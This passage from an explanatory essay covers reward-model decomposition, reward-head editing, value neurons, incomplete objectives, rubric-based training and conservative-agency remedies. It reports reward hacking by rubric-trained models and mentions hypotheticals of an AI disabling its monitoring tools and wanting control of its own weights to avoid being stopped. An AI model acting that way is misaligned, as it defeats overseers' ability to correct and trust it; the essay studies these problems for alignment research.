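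On data from 200 users, the model correctly predicted 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the reward model the researchers started from. Setting all the personal weights to zero made almost no difference. When the researchers added an artificial preference to another dataset, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could find personal tastes when they were strong enough. They acknowledge that it might have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

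Eldagla and colleagues also compared the shared part with 11 concepts to try to name what it rewarded. Researchers can locate a concept inside a network by having a language model write contrasting texts and measuring how the network's activity differs between them. The choice of language model affected the result, and this effect was larger than the similarities the team was trying to measure. A name obtained this way is therefore weak evidence of what a reward model values.

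### Editing a reward head

An engineer can also edit a reward model that has only one score. Such a model represents a response as a long list of numbers and multiplies each by a weight. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes these final weights without retraining the rest of the network.

For example, suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy and confident tone, with weights of 3 and 2. A good response with values (2, 0) scores 6, and a misleading one with values (1, 2) scores 7. Subtracting the good response's values from the misleading one's gives (−1, 2). HARVE removes the part of the weights that points in this direction, which changes them from (3, 2) to (3.2, 1.6). Both responses now score 6.4. If HARVE subtracts 1.25 times as much, the weights become (3.25, 1.5), and the good response scores 6.5 while the misleading one scores 6.25. Liu and colleagues used multiples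 between 1.1 and 2.5 for the models they edited.

They tested eight reward models on pairs of good and misleading responses, including legal answers with made-up authorities or missing caveats. For each model, they calculated the directions from the kinds of error it handled worst, then tested it on new pairs. On those kinds of error, the edited models chose the good response over 20 percentage points more often on average, a larger improvement than retraining the models on the same examples produced. On the other kinds, five models improved and three got worse by up to 2 points.

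The edits also affected more than the tricks they targeted. On a separate benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on difficult chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. The directions partly reflected general writing style. Removing only the style part didn't help on average, and removing only the rest helped much less than removing the whole direction, so the flaw was not a single feature that an engineer could identify and delete.

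Liu and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited reward models. Better choices between fixed pairs of responses don't show that a policy trained with those models would behave better, because training would push the policy toward exploiting any remaining errors, as it did with ensembles.

### Neurons that track success

A language model may carry something like a value function even if nobody designed a separate output for it. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe did about as well when they limited its input to fewer than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers the model passes from layer to layer.

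Predictions made before a model began to answer averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the length of the question alone scored 0.62. By the end of an answer, the predictions mostly scored above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track prediction errors. To measure these errors, they had the model finish the same partial solution many times and counted how often it succeeded. If a new paragraph raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, the prediction error is about +0.4. A small set of neurons tracked these changes, and the researchers used them to choose between possible next steps. This raised average accuracy on mathematics problems to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method.

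To test whether the value neurons matter, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in one early layer to zero. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Factual recall, which they tested for one of these layers, barely changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. Removing such neurons could disrupt reasoning whether or not they represent value.

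Even if the interpretation is right, these neurons track a single quantity, the chance of a correct answer. They might help an operator see that a model is likely to fail, but they wouldn't show whether it values honesty more than approval. Setting them to zero made the model worse at reasoning, and there is no sign that it changed the model's goal.

### What a component's name leaves out

Separate training signals make a component's name more reliable, but not completely reliable. If the mouse has met hawks only at dusk, its threat predictor may have learned to respond to fading light. The value in the threat column will then be low when a hawk appears at noon. The label correctly describes the signal that trained the predictor, but not what the predictor responds to.

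Components can also share an error. Suppose flattery adds 0.5 to a response's score for helpfulness and 0.5 to its score for clarity. An operator who drops the clarity score removes only half of the reward for flattery, and also loses whatever that score measured correctly.

A component also does not show why the system predicts it. In the strategy game, the bars showed that the agent expected damage to friendly forts, but the researchers had to examine the learning algorithm to find out why. The same limitation applies to Byrnes's example of an AI that might disable its monitoring tools. If doing so would help it carry out yesterday's command, the plan's high value would appear under "yesterday's command", just as it would for a harmless plan with the same purpose. The components would show which reward the plan served but not whether the means were acceptable. Byrnes says he hopes to make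 the value function less useless for interpretability, not to solve the problem.

### Habits that outlast the edit

Changing the values does not change the policy. Byrnes imagines an alien that removes a person's desire to be admired by people they look up to. The person would still think of telling jokes or watching football, and might sometimes do these things out of habit. But with separate values, he argues, any such plan would seem unappealing as soon as they considered it. He thinks this probably makes the scheme useful as part of a system for controlling an AI, though not a full solution. An AI is most dangerous, he reasons, when it comes up with clever new plans, and it would almost certainly consult its values then.

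How a change to the separate scores affects an AI's behavior depends on the AI's design. A typical chatbot doesn't use its reward model when it answers a user, because trainers use the reward model only to adjust the policy. If they drop a component from the reward, the chatbot will behave as before until they train it again. If the system instead writes several answers and uses the reward model to choose one, the change takes effect immediately, but the system can still only choose from answers the old policy writes.

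An agent that does consult its values has a similar limitation. The mouse changed its choice at once because it was already comparing both ports. A mouse whose policy had learned never to consider the left port would not go there, however high that port's new value was. Byrnes also accepts that an AI with long-term goals would want to control the weights itself, because anyone who can change them can stop it from reaching those goals.

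## What happens when a needed reward dimension is missing?

Suppose the hawk at the left port is real, and the mouse has no threat predictor. Its totals are the same as when the experimenters left out the threat column, 0.8 for the left port and 0.7 for the right, so it goes left, towards the hawk. The water and food predictions are exactly right, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem. An ensemble wouldn't help either, because every member would leave out threat.

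### Why optimizing part of a list drives down the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a robot's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In the model, the person always wants more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot improves its objective as far as it can.

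Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. Here is one path the system might take if no attribute can fall below zero:

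| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be pleased at first, since the true total rises along with the rewarded total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true total rose and then fell whichever two of the four attributes the designers rewarded.

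Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were not, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, so it would not have settled.

The lowest level might be tolerable, as it nearly is in the table. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's situation ends up worse than any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. This usually happens when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or uses up more resources. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. If the first condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever while the person's situation kept returning to an acceptable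 level.

The theorem applies to any incomplete list. In the limit, an objective that covers 99 of 100 attributes fails just as one that covers a single attribute does. But the theorem doesn't establish how long optimization helps before it does harm, and a system that stopped at the second row of the table would have done very well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore includes limits on optimization among the proposed remedies. The result also depends on competition for resources. If the robot can leave an unlisted attribute alone without giving up anything on the listed ones, it has no reason to lower it.

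### Holding the rest still, or changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every unlisted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is safe but can be restrictive. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already use the other two, so the robot could not improve anything.

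Alternatively, the designers could keep changing the objective. At each review, they would reward the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. These are revenue and engagement at the start, but once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop the robot or reward different attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if reviews are frequent enough and the robot never lowers an attribute without using the resources it frees. A wasteful robot could wreck diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

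Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the designers reward only the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources, and hold the others fixed. The system might first trade diversity against revenue until both are 5, then well-being against engagement, reaching the maximum of 20 in two rounds. But the designers need to know how much well-being there is and how much it matters, and they left well-being out of the reward because they couldn't measure it.

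### When a bonus does harm

Economists had found a related problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the argument that paying teachers for test results would draw their effort away from curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. It also analyses a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that effort is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, would move all of it to speed. If careless work is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage, even if speed can be measured perfectly.

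Less extreme cases call for a smaller bonus. When the worker does some of both tasks and the measure is accurate, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If both kinds are worth 1 and d is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If d is 1.5, it should be −0.5, a penalty for work that is useful in itself. If the tasks help each other, so that d is −0.5, the bonus should be 1.5. An omission can therefore be harmless when the missing quality tends to improve along with the listed ones.

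Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. This helps only if the tasks can be separated, unlike writing a medical answer and taking care over it.

### Twenty-six criteria per question

Trainers of language models now often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A second language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics are a good way to test whether longer lists prevent omissions.

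Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge. The rubrics they examined averaged about 26 criteria per prompt. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not given them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

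About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is hard to fix, because people can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead or ramble. Their evidence for the cause is correlational, and the comparison uses models as judges.

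*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. After training on medical rubrics, a small model's score on the usual kind of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that prompt, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. The researchers then grouped the training criteria without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss.

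Their full method also gives each group of criteria a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if an answer, for example, delays urgent care. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8, but most of the loss relative to the untrained model remained. The rule for combining criteria therefore matters, though the failure clauses work partly by adding what the rubrics had left out. When the researchers inserted a needless high-risk test into sample answers before any training, the plain sum barely changed, while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8 points. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the closest thing here to a fixed wage, restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning.

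### Ways to repair a rubric

One response is to look for the missing dimensions. *RubricArmor* (2026) adversarially revises machine-written rubrics and adds checks that the first version omitted, such as a check on a fact. *DR Tulu* (2025) changes its rubrics during training, which resembles the regular reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) assumes that the list of criteria will stay incomplete. Its method rewards both the share of criteria an answer covers (recall) and the share of its content that is warranted and correct (precision), using a standard formula that gives a low score if either is low. When the two are weighted equally, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 scores 0.72. Padding therefore lowers the score even if no criterion forbids that particular kind.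 The method is worse at detecting missing content than padding, because an answer that never mentions an emergency can still be accurate in everything it does mention.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. In its science experiment, the model's score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used full rubrics, and 16.4 points when training dropped about half of the criteria. Missing criteria were only one cause of the decline. Others included errors by the weaker judge that provided the reward. The method also can't add criteria that were never in the rubric.

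A listed reward can also have no effect. *RuACT* (2026) reports that about 61% of the criteria observed during training were inactive, meaning the model either could not meet them or already did. Such a criterion favours none of the answers, like the accuracy reward in a group with no correct answer, and this adds to the drift towards whichever listed reward is easiest to earn.

Adding a reward dimension can even make things worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that mistakenly include a means to the goal. Suppose a robot needs a key to open a chest worth 100, and then needs about 1,000 steps to find the next key. Holding a key carries a penalty of 1 per step. If a designer adds a reward of 5 per step for holding a key, the robot will hold its first key forever, because holding it earns a net 4 per step and opening chests earns about 0.1.

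### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could instead assume that its reward is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The agent works out which true rewards could have led the designer to choose that reward, then plans cautiously in new environments.

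If the mouse's designer never saw a hawk during training, the designer would have written the same reward whether hawks were bad, harmless or good. Suppose the mouse considers weights of −1, 0 and 1 on the 0.5 units of hawk at the left port. The left port is then worth 0.3, 0.8 or 1.3, and the right port is worth 0.7. A mouse that goes by the average of 0.8 still chooses left and meets the hawk, while one that goes by the worst case of 0.3 chooses right. The mouse can use its uncertainty to see which port is risky, but it avoids the hawk only if it also chooses cautiously.

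Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach can help reduce side effects and reward hacking. But a cautious agent would also avoid harmless new things, such as an unfamiliar carpet. And if hawks had been present in training and the designer had overlooked the harm, the agent would wrongly conclude that the designer didn't mind them. The agent also can't be uncertain about the value of hawks if its description of the world has no feature that distinguishes them from shadows.

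### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, doesn't try to guess the missing reward. The agent learns how well it could pursue several auxiliary rewards, and pays a penalty for any action that changes those prospects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the calculation. If Qᵢ(a) is the best total the agent could get for auxiliary reward i after action a, and a₀ is doing nothing, then one version is

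adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(a₀)

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 for taking a short route that smashes a vase and 0.8 for going around. It can expect to earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary rewards if it does nothing, and 4, 8 and 3 if it smashes the vase. Smashing the vase changes these values by a total of 9, compared with a do-nothing total of 24, so the penalty is λ × 9/24, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If going around changes none of the three values, the robot prefers it whenever λ is above about 0.53, even though nobody told it that vases matter.

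The auxiliary rewards needn't resemble what people want. According to the abstract reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated ones still led agents to behave conservatively and effectively in a range of small grid worlds. This is the most surprising result among the remedies because it means a designer can protect some things without specifying them. The evidence is limited, though, because an agent in a grid world can learn what it could achieve far more completely than one in a hospital.

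Penalizing increases as well as decreases keeps the agent from gaining an incentive to preserve or manipulate particular abilities, but it also discourages useful changes. The agent's behavior depends heavily on λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ during use to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, which still requires someone to recognize those outcomes.

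The method protects the agent's options, but some harms don't reduce them. A mouse killed by a hawk can't get any more rewards, so a mouse that had learned this would avoid the left port. But a robot that humiliated a patient might be just as able to pursue all its other goals afterwards.

### Salt and thiamine

Evolution also determined which reward dimensions animals have, and rats evolved a separate appetite for sodium. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, calls it a unique motivational state in which the hormones angiotensin and aldosterone play central roles. According to *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference*, a sodium shortage makes even very salty food more palatable to rats the first time they experience one, which fits the salt-lever experiment. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* notes that the causal evidence in people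 is more limited.

Rats also need thiamine (vitamin B1), but they seem to have no such appetite for it. In *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, Rozin and Kalat (1971) argue that learning explains most specific hungers, and thiamine is their main example. A rat on a deficient diet falls ill and comes to dislike its taste. Ordinary learning would not easily link the taste to the illness, because the illness comes long after the meal and many other things happen in between. Rozin and Kalat propose that rats can learn over long delays and connect illness more readily with tastes than with other cues.

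Thiamine-deficient rats may learn preferences as well as aversions. Zahorik and Maier gave deficient rats a distinctive flavour while they recovered. The rats later preferred it to new flavours and to those they associated with the deficiency, and the preference lasted after they were well.

So a general signal of getting better or worse can stand in for a missing thiamine dimension. It would work for any deficiency that makes a rat feel ill soon enough for the rat to connect the illness with its food. But the rat has to become ill first, whereas a sodium-deficient rat can seek salt before it has ever felt salt relieve the deficiency. Protein seems to work more like thiamine than sodium. *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference* cites an experiment in which rats lacking one amino acid took about 30 minutes to start eating more of it, which suggests that they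 had to learn from its effects.

### Do more predictors reduce omission or only move it?

A threat predictor would solve the mouse's problem, and Byrnes's hundreds of innate signals would solve many others. But each addition covers a need that people already know about or that arose during evolution. In the rubric experiments, longer lists improved the qualities people could easily write down, while brevity and relevance, which are harder to list, got worse. Vamplew and colleagues hope that people could review an agent's separate goals, but this has the same limit, because reviewing the scores won't reveal a goal that has no score.

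Predictions without a reward attached make a missing reward quicker to fix, though they don't prevent the omission. A mouse that predicts hawks but gives them a weight of zero still goes left. As with successor features, its choice changes as soon as someone notices the mistake and corrects the weight.

Researchers could measure the benefit of longer rubrics by writing a large pool of criteria for each prompt, hiding some, and training separate models on 5, 10 or 25 of the rest. If the models trained on longer rubrics did better on the hidden criteria, the added criteria would be protecting qualities missing from the rubrics. If all the models declined equally on the hidden criteria, each added criterion would be protecting only the quality it describes.
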